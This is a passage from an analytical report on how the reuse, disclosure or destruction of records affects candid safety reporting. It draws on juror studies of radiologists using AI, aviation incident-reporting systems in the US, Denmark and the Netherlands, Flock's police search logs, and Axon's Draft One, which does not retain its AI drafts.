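Lawsuits give organisations a different reason to worry about their logs. In 2025 Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein (not the Bernstein of the factory study) and colleagues asked 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist whom a patient's side was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that participants were randomly divided among five versions of the case. In one version there was no AI system. In the others, an AI system had either missed the abnormality as well or found it, and some participants also learned how often the system was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report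 on a radiology news site, gives the share who sided with the patient:

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors told that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; jurors told that half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

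When the radiologist had rejected an AI finding, the share of jurors siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. With roughly 130 people in each group, the margin of error on each difference is about 11 points, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is uncertain. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, its error did not reliably protect the radiologist unless jurors also knew the AI's error rate.

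A hospital that thinks only about lawsuits would probably see more risk than benefit in storing the AI system's output. The stored output can badly hurt the defence when the system was right, and on its own it helps little when the system was wrong. Patients also rarely sue when a radiologist overrides a false alarm. If a radiologist rejected 100 alarms and was right about 95 of them, a court would still see only some of the other five.

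Deleting the outputs would remove records that could embarrass a radiologist but could also help the defense in court. Telling jurors that half of the system's alarms were false reduced the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain-bleed case, although it helped much less in the cancer case. A hospital can calculate the false-alarm rate for its own patients only if it keeps the alarms, including those its radiologists rejected, and later checks who was right.

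The experiment measured jurors' opinions, and nobody in it had to decide whether to save an output, so hospitals' motive to discard outputs is an inference. The question matters in practice, since *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. The same article cites a survey in which fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress for more than half of breast-imaging specialists. The experiment's comparison case also had no AI system, so the experiment did not test how jurors respond when a hospital has used a system and discarded its findings. Jurors who learned about the deletion might well be harsher than those who saw the output.

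A radiologist can avoid leaving a damaging disagreement on file by agreeing with the AI system more often. Research on treatment decisions suggests that physicians face a similar pressure to agree. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject the advice. They note that court-appointed experts determine liability in some legal systems, so findings about jurors may not apply there. If doctors respond to this pressure by accepting doubtful outputs, the hospital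 will record fewer overrides and its AI system will look more accurate than it is.

Some records help the defence. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* is a follow-up study by Michael Bernstein's group with 282 participants. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in every version of the case, but had reviewed the scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% of participants found against the radiologist after one review, compared with 53% after two. In an interview with AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, two of the researchers stressed the importance of careful documentation. A hospital that wants to limit its liability therefore has reason to keep evidence of diligence, such as a timestamped record of a second review, even though it would prefer to discard records of disagreement with the AI. AJMC also reported that nobody yet knows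 whether a second review would help when the AI system had missed the abnormality.

### A direct test of log reuse

None of these experiments randomised the reuse of an AI oversight log and then measured safety reports. Such a test would be feasible in an organisation like the benefits office. Managers would promise one group of caseworkers that the log is only for safety, and tell another group that override rates and stated reasons will also count in appraisals. Researchers would add test claims with known faults, such as a misread payslip, to both groups' queues and count how many faults each caseworker met, corrected and reported. They would need to count corrections and reports separately, since the threat of appraisal might make people check more carefully and report less.

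The experiment would need about 58 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if each person met one planted fault and reuse of the log cut the share reported from 75% to 50%. It would need more people if it assigned whole offices to groups, because colleagues influence one another. A third group could learn halfway through that managers had been reading the log from the start, which would show whether candour collapses when people find out, as the Danish doctor's story suggests it might. But the researchers would have to deceive those caseworkers or find an employer that had already deceived its own.

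## Aviation: reporting before and after the rules changed

Several times, aviation regulators have changed who may use a safety report and for what purpose, and officials sometimes compared the number of reports before and after. Other things usually changed at the same time, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment. But they involve real incidents, reported by pilots and air traffic controllers who had licences and jobs to lose.

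### Immunity for near collisions

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes American flight rules and punishes people who break them. From 1959 it also encouraged pilots to report near midair collisions, but it came to believe that many didn't because they feared enforcement. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), a circular to pilots and controllers, therefore offered immunity for a year. If anyone reported a near collision, the agency would take no action against anyone involved, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. It would also keep the report and the names from the public if the reporter asked in writing. A later circular, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), extended the offer to the end of 1971.

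The FAA then withdrew immunity. In a January 1972 circular, *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, it still asked for reports and said it would respond with corrective action, not discipline. Most surviving accounts of the result come from people defending a later immunity scheme before Congress in 1979. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a legal history, Eisenbraun (1980) repeats their account that reports fell dramatically and that the FAA gave up the programme because it received so few.

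According to that account, the FAA revoked immunity after about a year, but the circulars show that immunity lasted four years. The account also gives no yearly report counts. The FAA cancelled its postage-free reporting form on the day immunity ended, and the new circular no longer offered to withhold names from the public. If reports did fall, the cause may have been the loss of immunity, confidentiality or the convenient form.

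### From the FAA to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to CALLBACK's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), an anniversary issue of an aviation safety newsletter. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

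The FAA launched a general reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It waived discipline for the reporter and for others involved in the incident, except in cases of crime, accident, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and controllers still had misgivings about reporting to the agency that could punish them. Eisenbraun writes that many who had contributed to the earlier near-collision study believed the FAA had manipulated their data or left some of it out.

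The FAA then asked NASA, which does aeronautical research but cannot discipline pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The waiver stayed much the same, yet Eisenbraun reports that volume rose about tenfold. A promise not to punish had failed when the FAA, the enforcement agency, collected the reports, which suggests that people care who holds a record as well as what the rules say about its use.

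The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule change, because the FAA had also negotiated with the main aviation organisations, agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database, and secured the organisations' promise to recommend the system to their members. Eisenbraun gives no counts behind the tenfold figure.

NASA's own counts begin with the new system. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) recorded 1,464 reports in the first three months, about 99% of them with the reporter's name. People had some reason to sign, because they got a receipt and NASA could ask them questions, but few would have signed if they expected NASA to pass their names to the FAA. Anyone who did expect that could choose not to report, so the figure doesn't measure how many people still distrusted the system.

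### How NASA handles a report

NASA's promise was confidentiality, not anonymity. A confidential report has an author whom the recipient knows but may not reveal, whereas an anonymous report has no known author. In the early years, NASA and its contractor handled each report in five steps:

1. **Screening.** A lawyer with aviation experience or a pilot read the report. If it described a crime, NASA sent it to the Justice Department, and if it described an accident, to the National Transportation Safety Board, in both cases with the name attached and a copy to the FAA. In the first three months NASA forwarded 12 accident reports and no criminal ones.
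2. **Callback.** An analyst with expertise in that kind of flying or in air traffic control decided whether the account was complete and, if not, telephoned the reporter. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.
3. **Removal of identities.** The analyst detached the strip that carried the reporter's name and posted it back as proof of filing. The analyst also deleted the names of people and companies, aircraft numbers and anything else that might identify the reporter. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours of receiving the report.
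4. **Analysis.** Analysts summarised and classified what remained and entered it in a database. If the hazard was urgent, they sent an alert, without names, to an organisation that could fix it.
5. **Destruction.** NASA destroyed the original after 45 days.

The FAA still needed a way to find out whether the waiver applied to an incident, so NASA kept a separate file that the FAA could query. It listed the date, time, place and type of each event, but no names. NASA deleted each entry 46 days after the event. According to Billings and colleagues, the FAA made 169 queries in the first three months and found a matching report 16 times.

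The current procedure is similar. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which runs to the end of 2023, says two analysts screen each report within five working days and choose which ones to analyse fully for the public database. NASA still returns the strip and destroys the paper and electronic originals.

Destroying reporters' names protects them from function creep more firmly than a promise does. A future FAA administrator could break a promise and a court could override it, but neither can obtain a name that has been destroyed. However, nobody can then go back to the reporter with a new question. Reynard adds that analysts are not allowed to check an account with anyone other than the reporter, so the database holds what reporters believed had happened. An office that handled its AI log this way would have to finish any technical investigation before deleting identifying details. If it deleted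 the reference to Holm's misread payslip too early, no engineer could reproduce the error.

### The fight over immunity in 1979

In March 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but had been unable to take another 116 because of the waiver. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. The waiver covered everyone involved in an incident, so one form could protect a whole crew, even if other people had watched them break the rules.

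John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the damage. He found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed the 45-day limit for querying NASA's file, and he traced another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. Pilots' and controllers' organisations said reporting would collapse without the waiver.

Some of them had misunderstood the plan. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association warned that nobody would provide details that the FAA could use to build a case, but under the plan the FAA would still never have seen the reports. The misunderstanding could have reduced reporting anyway.

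The two sides compromised, and from 1 July 1979 the waiver protected only the person who filed the report. That person had to prove they had sent it within ten days and have no earlier violation on record. The FAA later limited the second condition to the previous five years. The violation had to be inadvertent and could not involve a crime or an accident. The FAA could now complete its investigation and record a violation, but it would not fine a person who met these conditions or suspend their licence.

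The FAA strengthened a different protection in the same year. A new regulation barred it from using NASA reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, again except for crimes and accidents. This is a use restriction, a rule against using a record for a named purpose. Reynard, who directed the NASA system, thought a reporting system might conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties but considered a use restriction essential. In the reporting model, a use restriction reduces the chance that a report will harm its author, while a waiver makes filing attractive in itself because it cancels a penalty that the FAA could have imposed based on other evidence.

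The change in the waiver allows a partial test of the claim that immunity is essential. The table below compares NASA's counts from before and after the change. The 1997 figure comes from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), which puts the starting level at about 3,000 a year, lower than the early records suggest.

| Period | Reports | Approximate yearly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
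| April to July 1976 | 1,464 | 5,900 | Billings and colleagues |
| April 1976 to early 1979 | 16,000 | over 5,000 | Eisenbraun |
| *July 1979: waiver narrowed* | | | |
| Mid-1979 to mid-1990s | 280,000 | 17,500 | Calculated from Eisenbraun and Reynard |
| 1997 | 32,000 | 32,000 | *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* |
| 2014 | 90,100 | 90,100 | NASA |
| 2019 | 107,879 | 107,879 | NASA |
| 2020 | 65,656 | 65,656 | NASA |
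| 2023 | 106,087 | 106,087 | NASA |

Reporting clearly survived the narrower waiver, though it may have fallen temporarily, since none of these sources gives a count for the year after July 1979. Four years later, in the outside assessment *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, Finlayson and Ims (1983) judged the system successful and recommended a similar one for nuclear plants. Its participants credited both NASA's independence and the waiver, but their opinions don't establish how much each contributed. The figures show that blanket immunity was unnecessary, but most people who reported an honest mistake still escaped punishment, so the figures can't show that a system would work with no immunity at all.

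The growth in reports also exaggerates any increase in candour, because there were more flights and people can now file online. The 1979 rule probably added reports too, since each crew member then had to file separately to be protected. NASA also receives reports electronically from programmes that airlines run for their own staff.

The content of the reports also suggests that people kept describing mistakes after the waiver narrowed. By early 1979, over 11,000 of the first 16,000 reports, about 69%, involved human error. In the mid-1990s, Reynard found errors, and confessions of them, in more than 70% of reports. But the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, because many early reports described somebody else's mistake.

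Controllers seem to have reacted differently from pilots. They wrote 44.5% of the first 14,000 or so reports, or more than 2,000 a year. According to CALLBACK's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996), NASA received 2,568 reports in March 1996. Only 83 came from controllers, equivalent to about 1,000 a year. The total had therefore grown about sixfold, while controllers' reports had fallen by half or more.

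In 1979 the president of the controllers' union predicted that controllers would be reluctant to report fully if doing so could implicate colleagues or pilots. The new waiver no longer protected anyone but the reporter. The decline fits his prediction but does not prove it, since the figure for 1996 covers a single month. Moore (1987) also recalls in *Aviation Safety* that the FAA fired three quarters of all controllers after a strike in 1981, and the new workforce may have had other reasons to avoid the system.

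### Denmark: disclosure, then secrecy

Denmark increased disclosure of aviation incident reports and then reduced it within four years. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish civil aviation authority, describes both changes. In 1997 the country's freedom-of-information law forced the authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. Airlines criticized the authority, and the accident investigation board stopped giving it additional information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996.

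This drop in reporting is better evidence about reuse than anything in the American record. Reporting was voluntary before and after, and the only change Christensen mentions is that outsiders could now read the reports. The reaction also resembles the Danish doctors' withdrawal from the general-practice database.

The evidence is still thin. Christensen gives the ratio but not the counts, and he gives no figure for 1997. He also worked for an authority that wanted the law changed. But fewer incidents could explain the halving only if Danish aviation had become much safer or much smaller, and neither seems likely in two years.

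In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law on reporting aviation incidents. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, describes the new system's three parts. It became illegal to fail to report an incident and illegal for the authorities to disclose a report, and prosecutors could no longer use a report to prosecute the person who filed it.

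Over the next two years, the rate of reports about flight operations was more than 75% higher than under the old system. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports in total. About 69% concerned flight operations, 24% air traffic control, 6% technical faults and 1% airports. Many of the roughly 870 air traffic reports described a type of incident that nobody had reported before. The increase lasted. Christensen gives an average of 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

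The Danish law made reporting compulsory as well as confidential. In the reporting model, it raised the penalty for staying silent and lowered the penalty for reporting, and either change should increase reporting. The authority also introduced new forms and categories, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from confidentiality, though people who argue for confidentiality are often drawn to the Danish figures. Legislators will have the same difficulty judging the results of AI incident-reporting laws if they introduce a duty to report and a protection for those who do at the same time.

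Part of the rise may also have been a recovery. If flight reports fell by half after the disclosures and stayed there, a 75% increase would bring them back to only 88% of their 1996 level. Denmark does not state which earlier period it used for comparison.

Reynard preferred voluntary systems because he thought compulsory ones produce more reports but shallower ones, from people who fill in the blanks and wonder how officials will use the answers. Neither Danish account measures the quality of reports, so the Danish experience does not show whether compulsory reports are shallower. The European Union nevertheless chose the Danish combination in a 2003 directive, which required member states to set up mandatory, confidential and non-punitive systems.

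### Prosecution in the Netherlands

In December 1998 an airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt, but Dutch prosecutors later charged three air traffic controllers with criminal offences. Bert Ruitenberg, a Dutch controller, wrote in 2002 that controllers filed about half as many incident reports after the prosecution.

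Controllers could reasonably react this way even if prosecutors never used a controller's report as evidence. Many incidents come to light only because somebody reports them, so staying silent makes an investigation less likely. Controllers may also have become more careful, but this would hardly have halved the number of incidents so quickly. Like the Danish figure, the Dutch one is a rough ratio from someone inside the profession. The two cases are more persuasive together than alone because the threats were different, public exposure in Denmark and a criminal court in the Netherlands.

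Sidney Dekker and Tom Laursen studied a change in the opposite direction in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007), which follows an air traffic control organisation as it replaced punishment for incidents with confidential reporting. A study of one organisation cannot show how such a change would work elsewhere. Counting reports could also miss part of the effect, because an organisation could receive the same number under either system but learn more from the confidential ones. An inquiry meant to find someone to punish may stop at the controller's mistake, while a confidential report may lead to a problem in procedures or working conditions.

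### Flight data and the gatekeeper

Airlines also collect flight data that doesn't depend on pilots choosing to report. Recorders on an airliner automatically log its speed, altitude, control movements and hundreds of other values, whether or not the crew noticed anything wrong. This data is aviation's closest equivalent to the automatic entries in an AI log, and it raises the same fear of reuse, since a chief pilot could search it for every imperfect landing.

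American airlines analyse flight data under programmes called flight operational quality assurance, or FOQA. After a flight, software searches the data for events such as an approach that was too fast or a landing that was too hard. Analysts then look for patterns, such as whether fast approaches are common at one airport, which they can do without knowing who was flying. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Safe Flight into the Next Millennium* (1998) noted that in 1997 a commission created by Congress had stressed the value of these programmes and of non-punitive reporting.

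Sometimes the airline needs an explanation that the data cannot supply. A fast approach could result from poor flying, a late instruction from a controller or a badly designed procedure. The airline therefore appoints a gatekeeper, normally a member of the pilots' union, who alone can link the data to a crew. The gatekeeper contacts the pilots, asks what happened and passes on the explanation without their names. The airline later deletes the link.

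A federal rule, 14 CFR 13.401, supports this arrangement by barring the FAA from using data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must give the FAA summary statistics, and the FAA can withdraw its approval of a programme that does not meet the requirements.

The enforcement rule restricts only the FAA. An airline's managers can still discipline pilots based on flight data unless its union agreement prevents it, and the rule does not by itself stop a court from ordering disclosure. Pilots therefore depend heavily on their union for protection from their employer. Staff without a union would find it harder to get a gatekeeper they trusted.

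The benefits office could copy most of the arrangement. Analysts would see that overrides were concentrated on claims with old payslips, but not which caseworkers had made them. A gatekeeper chosen by the staff could then ask Holm what she had noticed. Removing her name from the log would not be enough, because a manager could still identify her by comparing the time of each decision with the staff rota. Airlines face the same risk, known as re-identification, because anyone with a flight number, a date and the crew roster can identify the pilots. The gatekeeper has to control those details as well as the names.

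The comparison does not hold for discretionary entries, because Holm can replace a useful reason with a bland one, whereas a pilot's choice of words cannot change the recorded speed of an approach. A gatekeeper who protects the automatic record can still learn nothing from a telephone call if the other person is unwilling to talk.

### What a count of reports can show

Officials have misread falling numbers of reports before. After the controllers' strike in 1981, the FAA often cited a decline in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. The Aviation Consumer Action Project, a consumer group, used the US Freedom of Information Act to obtain the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that a significant number had never reached the FAA's database.

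The agency then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. According to Moore, near misses had been rising steadily since the strike. Pilots had reported the missing incidents, but some local offices had not forwarded the reports, and headquarters had left others out because nobody had investigated them. Public access allowed outsiders to find the error, although it appears to have silenced reporters in Denmark.

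A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. Pilots reported 758 near collisions in 1985, more than in any of the three preceding years, yet there were 24 mid-air collisions that year, the second-lowest total in 20 years. Moore explains that a near collision had no minimum distance, so the FAA counted any encounter that a pilot considered a near collision. Air traffic was also growing, which increased the number of encounters.

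Report counts therefore need to be read alongside a measure of activity. NASA's total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the obvious cause was the pandemic, which grounded much of the world's fleet, rather than a loss of candour. In ordinary years the cause is less obvious. *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining* (2026), an article in the US Air Force safety magazine *The Mobility Forum*, discusses a voluntary programme whose reports were on course to fall from 688 in one year to 543 in the next. It suggests that crews may have flown less, had too much paperwork or not understood the programme's value, but does not establish which.

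The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a foundation that serves charter airlines, shows a similar decline. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, while recorded violations fell from six to none. The foundation suggests seasonal effects, safer flying and lower participation as possible reasons. The fall in violations would support safer flying as the explanation only if the foundation learned of violations independently of the reports. If it counted them from the reports, lower participation would reduce both figures.

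In the autumn of 2002, the Danish authority ran a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission. Christensen gives the number of incursions in private aviation as 23 that year, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. Anyone judging the campaign after one year would have concluded that it had made matters worse, but the rise may have come from pilots learning to recognise and report incursions. The later fall may reflect fewer actual incursions, though the counts alone are not enough to rule out that pilots lost interest in reporting.

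The severity of reported incidents can help distinguish these explanations. In an official US table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, the total falls from 758 in 1985 to 102 in 2011, and the most dangerous category falls from 180 to 14, or from 24% of the total to 14%. If pilots had merely grown tired of reporting, they would probably have stopped reporting trivial encounters first, and the dangerous share would have risen. Its fall suggests that some of the improvement was real. But the table carries a warning that voluntary reports may not be representative, and pilots who feared punishment might have hidden the worst cases first, which would also have lowered the dangerous share.

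Automatic records allow a stronger test. Suppose an airline's flight data show 40 badly flown approaches a month, and pilots report 10 of them. The airline then starts using reports in appraisals. The data still show 40, but pilots now report only 4. The share reported has fallen from a quarter to a tenth, and safer flying cannot explain the drop. The airline would need a gatekeeper to match reports with flights without exposing the crews. None of the national comparisons includes such a check, which would work only for events that software can recognise.

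A misunderstanding between a pilot and a controller may leave no trace in flight data, and in such cases a few candid reports can be more useful than any trend. Eisenbraun describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night in the late 1970s. Air traffic control had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet, and he had to ask at least three times before anyone told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His report to NASA was the second of its kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

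## AI audit logs opened to the public and the courts

Denmark's aviation authority received half as many incident reports after outsiders gained the right to read them. Since 2025, American journalists, campaigners and litigants have gained access to the logs of several AI systems. Nobody has published before-and-after counts of safety reports for these systems, so most of the evidence comes from the logs and from what companies and police officials said when they changed them.

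### Flock's licence-plate searches

Flock Safety supplies police with cameras that photograph passing vehicles and software that reads their plates. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* puts the network at about 120,000 cameras. Officers can search their own agency's cameras and those of thousands of other agencies, and must type a reason for each search.

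Flock keeps two logs of these searches. One records searches by an agency's own officers. The other, the Network Audit, records every search of an agency's cameras, including searches by officers elsewhere. Until December 2025, an entry in the Network Audit included the officer's name and agency, the time, the plate, the typed reason and sometimes a case number. The company advertised this log as a safeguard. In June 2025 its chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote that each search and its reason were "preserved permanently" in the log of every agency whose cameras the search had covered.

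This copying also made the log easy for outsiders to obtain. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) reproduces an entry for an October 2024 search by Houston police that covered 5,888 camera networks. A journalist could file a public-records request for that entry with any of the agencies running those networks, and needed only one to comply.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media began publishing what it found in such logs, and local reporters followed. The reasons entered for thousands of searches included terms such as "immigration" or "ICE" (the federal immigration enforcement agency). An officer in Texas had written "had an abortion, search for female". The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, points out that nobody would have noticed this search if the officer had left out "abortion".

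Flock responded in June with a filter that left Illinois cameras out of a search if the officer's typed reason suggested a purpose that Illinois law prohibits, such as immigration enforcement. The reason field, originally an explanation for auditors, now also determined what an officer could see. An officer could keep the Illinois results by typing "investigation" instead of "immigration". Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had negotiated a similar filter for his state, concluded in October that officers could easily get around it.

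Several police departments released logs without blacking out the license plates. Cris van Pelt, a critic of Flock, combined the logs into a searchable website, HaveIBeenFlocked. According to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*, the site claims to cover more than 2.3 million plates and tens of millions of searches.

On 9 December 2025 a Flock executive, Chris Colwell, emailed police customers about the disclosures. Colwell (2025), in *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, announced that officers would have to choose an offence type from a menu and that the network log would lose several fields:

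| Field in the network log | Before | Under the December 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Searching agency and date | yes | yes |
| Officer's name | yes | no |
| Plate searched | yes | no |
| Vehicle description | yes | no |
| Reason typed by the officer | yes | no |
| Offence type chosen from a menu | no | yes |

Colwell gave 31 January as the target date, but one agency told a records requester that names, plates and vehicle descriptions had disappeared on 11 December. The announced cuts applied to the network log, not to an agency's log of its own officers. An agency worried about a search of its cameras could still use the search's unique identifier to ask the searching agency about it, but could no longer see for itself that one officer had looked up the same plate hundreds of times.

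### The case for removing names and plates

Colwell said the cuts would protect officers and active investigations. Flock also told companies hosting van Pelt's site that the site posed an immediate threat to public safety. Police officials feared that people would use it to retaliate against officers, but 404 Media found that the officials offered no evidence of this.

The danger to investigations is more plausible. The released logs revealed many active cases, and a suspect who found their plate on the site would know that police were looking for them. The logs also exposed people whom police had merely looked up. Van Pelt's software caught one entry in which somebody had pasted an entire police record about a fatal hit-and-run, including the defendant's name and date of birth, into the case-number field.

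Flock removed fields from the network log instead of asking agencies to redact them before release. Thousands of agencies hold copies, so a mistake by one could expose the investigations of others. Removing the fields prevents such mistakes, but it also hides that information from police agencies that had a legitimate reason to check who was searching their cameras.

Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* says that the menu also serves to make audit reports clearer and help prevent prohibited searches. A required category is probably more useful than a blank or a joke, and an auditor can count categories more easily than sentences. The public log therefore became more consistent, but officers choosing from a menu of offences can no longer enter the kind of detail in the Texas entry that exposed the most controversial search.

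### Whether publicity made officers vaguer

A police intelligence centre in the Houston area, whose members include the FBI and ICE, told officers to be "as vague as permissible" when giving reasons for Flock searches. According to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’ About Why They Use Flock*, the aim was to keep sensitive information from being released through public-records requests. The warning mentions HaveIBeenFlocked, so it was issued after the logs went online, but it may have come before or after Flock's December changes.

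Most claims that disclosure discourages candour rely on inference, but this is direct evidence of motive, because police officials put the instruction in writing and gave disclosure as the reason. It does not show that officers followed the advice, and many of them were already vague. The Houston entry from October 2024, seven months before the reporting began, listed "INV" as the reason. The ACLU cites a finding by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that more than 14% of 11.4 million nationwide searches, or about 1.6 million, listed only the word "investigation" as the reason.

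Some entries suggest that officers expected nobody to read the log. ACLU researchers found that in September 2025, Flock's system accepted searches from one Oregon police department that gave the reason as "investigation" 111 times and as "hehehe" 20 times. Haste, habit and the lack of any standard for a good reason could explain most of these entries. Flock's filter may also have contributed, since it gave officers an incentive to avoid certain words whether or not a journalist would ever see them.

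In one exchange of text messages, an officer on a task force with federal agents told colleagues that he could no longer use Flock through another officer's account. He explained that someone had apparently entered "immigration" as the reason for a search, drawing "undue attention" to the account. Anyone reading that message would learn to avoid the word. But the exchange concerns a single account, and whoever withdrew access may have objected to the account sharing or the searches rather than the word.

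A better test would compare the monthly share of vague reasons before and after May 2025. It would separate searches that covered states with a keyword filter from other searches, because the filter and the publicity arrived within weeks of each other. Since the December changes, outsiders can no longer use the network log to extend such a comparison and would need each agency's log of its own officers' searches.

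### Misuse that outsiders found

Outside access also revealed uses of the system that internal oversight had not. Every agency whose cameras were included in an immigration search already had the entry in its own log, but it was journalists who made the pattern public. Flock did not routinely audit its customers' searches, and its spokesman told the press that it was not the company's job "to police the police". After the abortion story, Flock audited all searches and reported no credible case of police using the system to find women seeking healthcare. The ACLU replied that such an audit could find only officers who had written down that purpose.

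When the police chief of Loveland, Colorado, raised concerns that federal agents were using the town's data, Flock told him that federal agencies no longer had access. The company later had to admit to pilot projects that gave two federal agencies direct access. Once the searches were public, agencies that shared data had more to act on than the company's word. The agency that described the December changes also said it had reviewed its sharing arrangements and cut off everyone outside its state.

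Internal checks have done better at catching officers who use the cameras for private reasons. In August 2026 the Savannah police department in Georgia fired six employees it accused of offences such as searching for friends and family. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better…* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the department learned of the misuse from an optional Flock auditing tool. The sheriff of Bibb County, also in Georgia, credited the same kind of tool with exposing three deputies. According to Kantra (2026), the tool was launched that April and looks for unusual patterns, such as an officer searching for one plate under several case numbers.

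These patterns consist mostly of entries the system records automatically, which an officer cannot disguise by typing "inv" in the reason field. Outsiders had been looking for similar patterns. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* argues that a stalking victim could enter her plate on the site and find her former partner's name beside hundreds of searches. Victims can no longer do this because names and plates were removed from the network log, so they now depend on the officer's department to notice the searches.

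A department has good reason to catch an officer who is stalking someone, but much less reason to look for the kind of searches that journalists exposed, which its leaders approve of or would rather not discuss. Internal and public audits are therefore poor substitutes for each other, even when they use the same log.

Rankin and Lauer report that by 1 January 2027 Flock will require every police customer to use the auditing tool and enter a case code for each search. When the tool detects abnormal searches, it will lock the officer out until the department reviews them. The company announced this after a Washington Post investigation found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, and after dozens of cities and agencies left Flock. Public pressure seems to have strengthened internal auditing within a year of the cuts to the shared log. The case codes may help less,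 since an officer can enter a false one and the public cannot tell from a code what the case is about.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

Flock removed information after outsiders had published it, whereas Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, designed a product so that one kind of record would never exist. The product, Draft One, uses a version of the model behind ChatGPT to turn body camera audio into a draft police report. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and add anything that nobody said aloud, and then signs a statement that the report is accurate.

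In 2025 EFF used public-records requests to obtain reports, emails, policies and settings from police agencies that had adopted Draft One, Axon's AI report-writing software, and read the company's manuals. The software logged that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but it did not keep the draft. Once the officer had copied the text into a report and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the AI had written. If the report described a threat that never happened, the officer could blame the software, and a defence lawyer could not check whether the AI had written that passage.

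Axon's product manager for generative AI said at a public discussion that not keeping drafts was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Prosecutors might have to give a retained draft to the defence in a criminal case, where any difference from the final report might help the defendant. This explanation fits Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, in which a firm avoids creating records that could later count against it. It is stronger evidence than the Flock sequence because a person responsible for the product explained the decision.

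Disclosure was probably not Axon's only consideration. Many police forces store their reports in another company's system and may not want extra copies elsewhere. Another Axon representative compared the software to a word processor, saying that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF rejects the comparison because a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors.

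Even counting the reports was difficult. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required each one to include a line disclosing the use of AI, and it could search for that line. Axon tracked which reports used the software and exported the data for one police department that was struggling to answer a records request.

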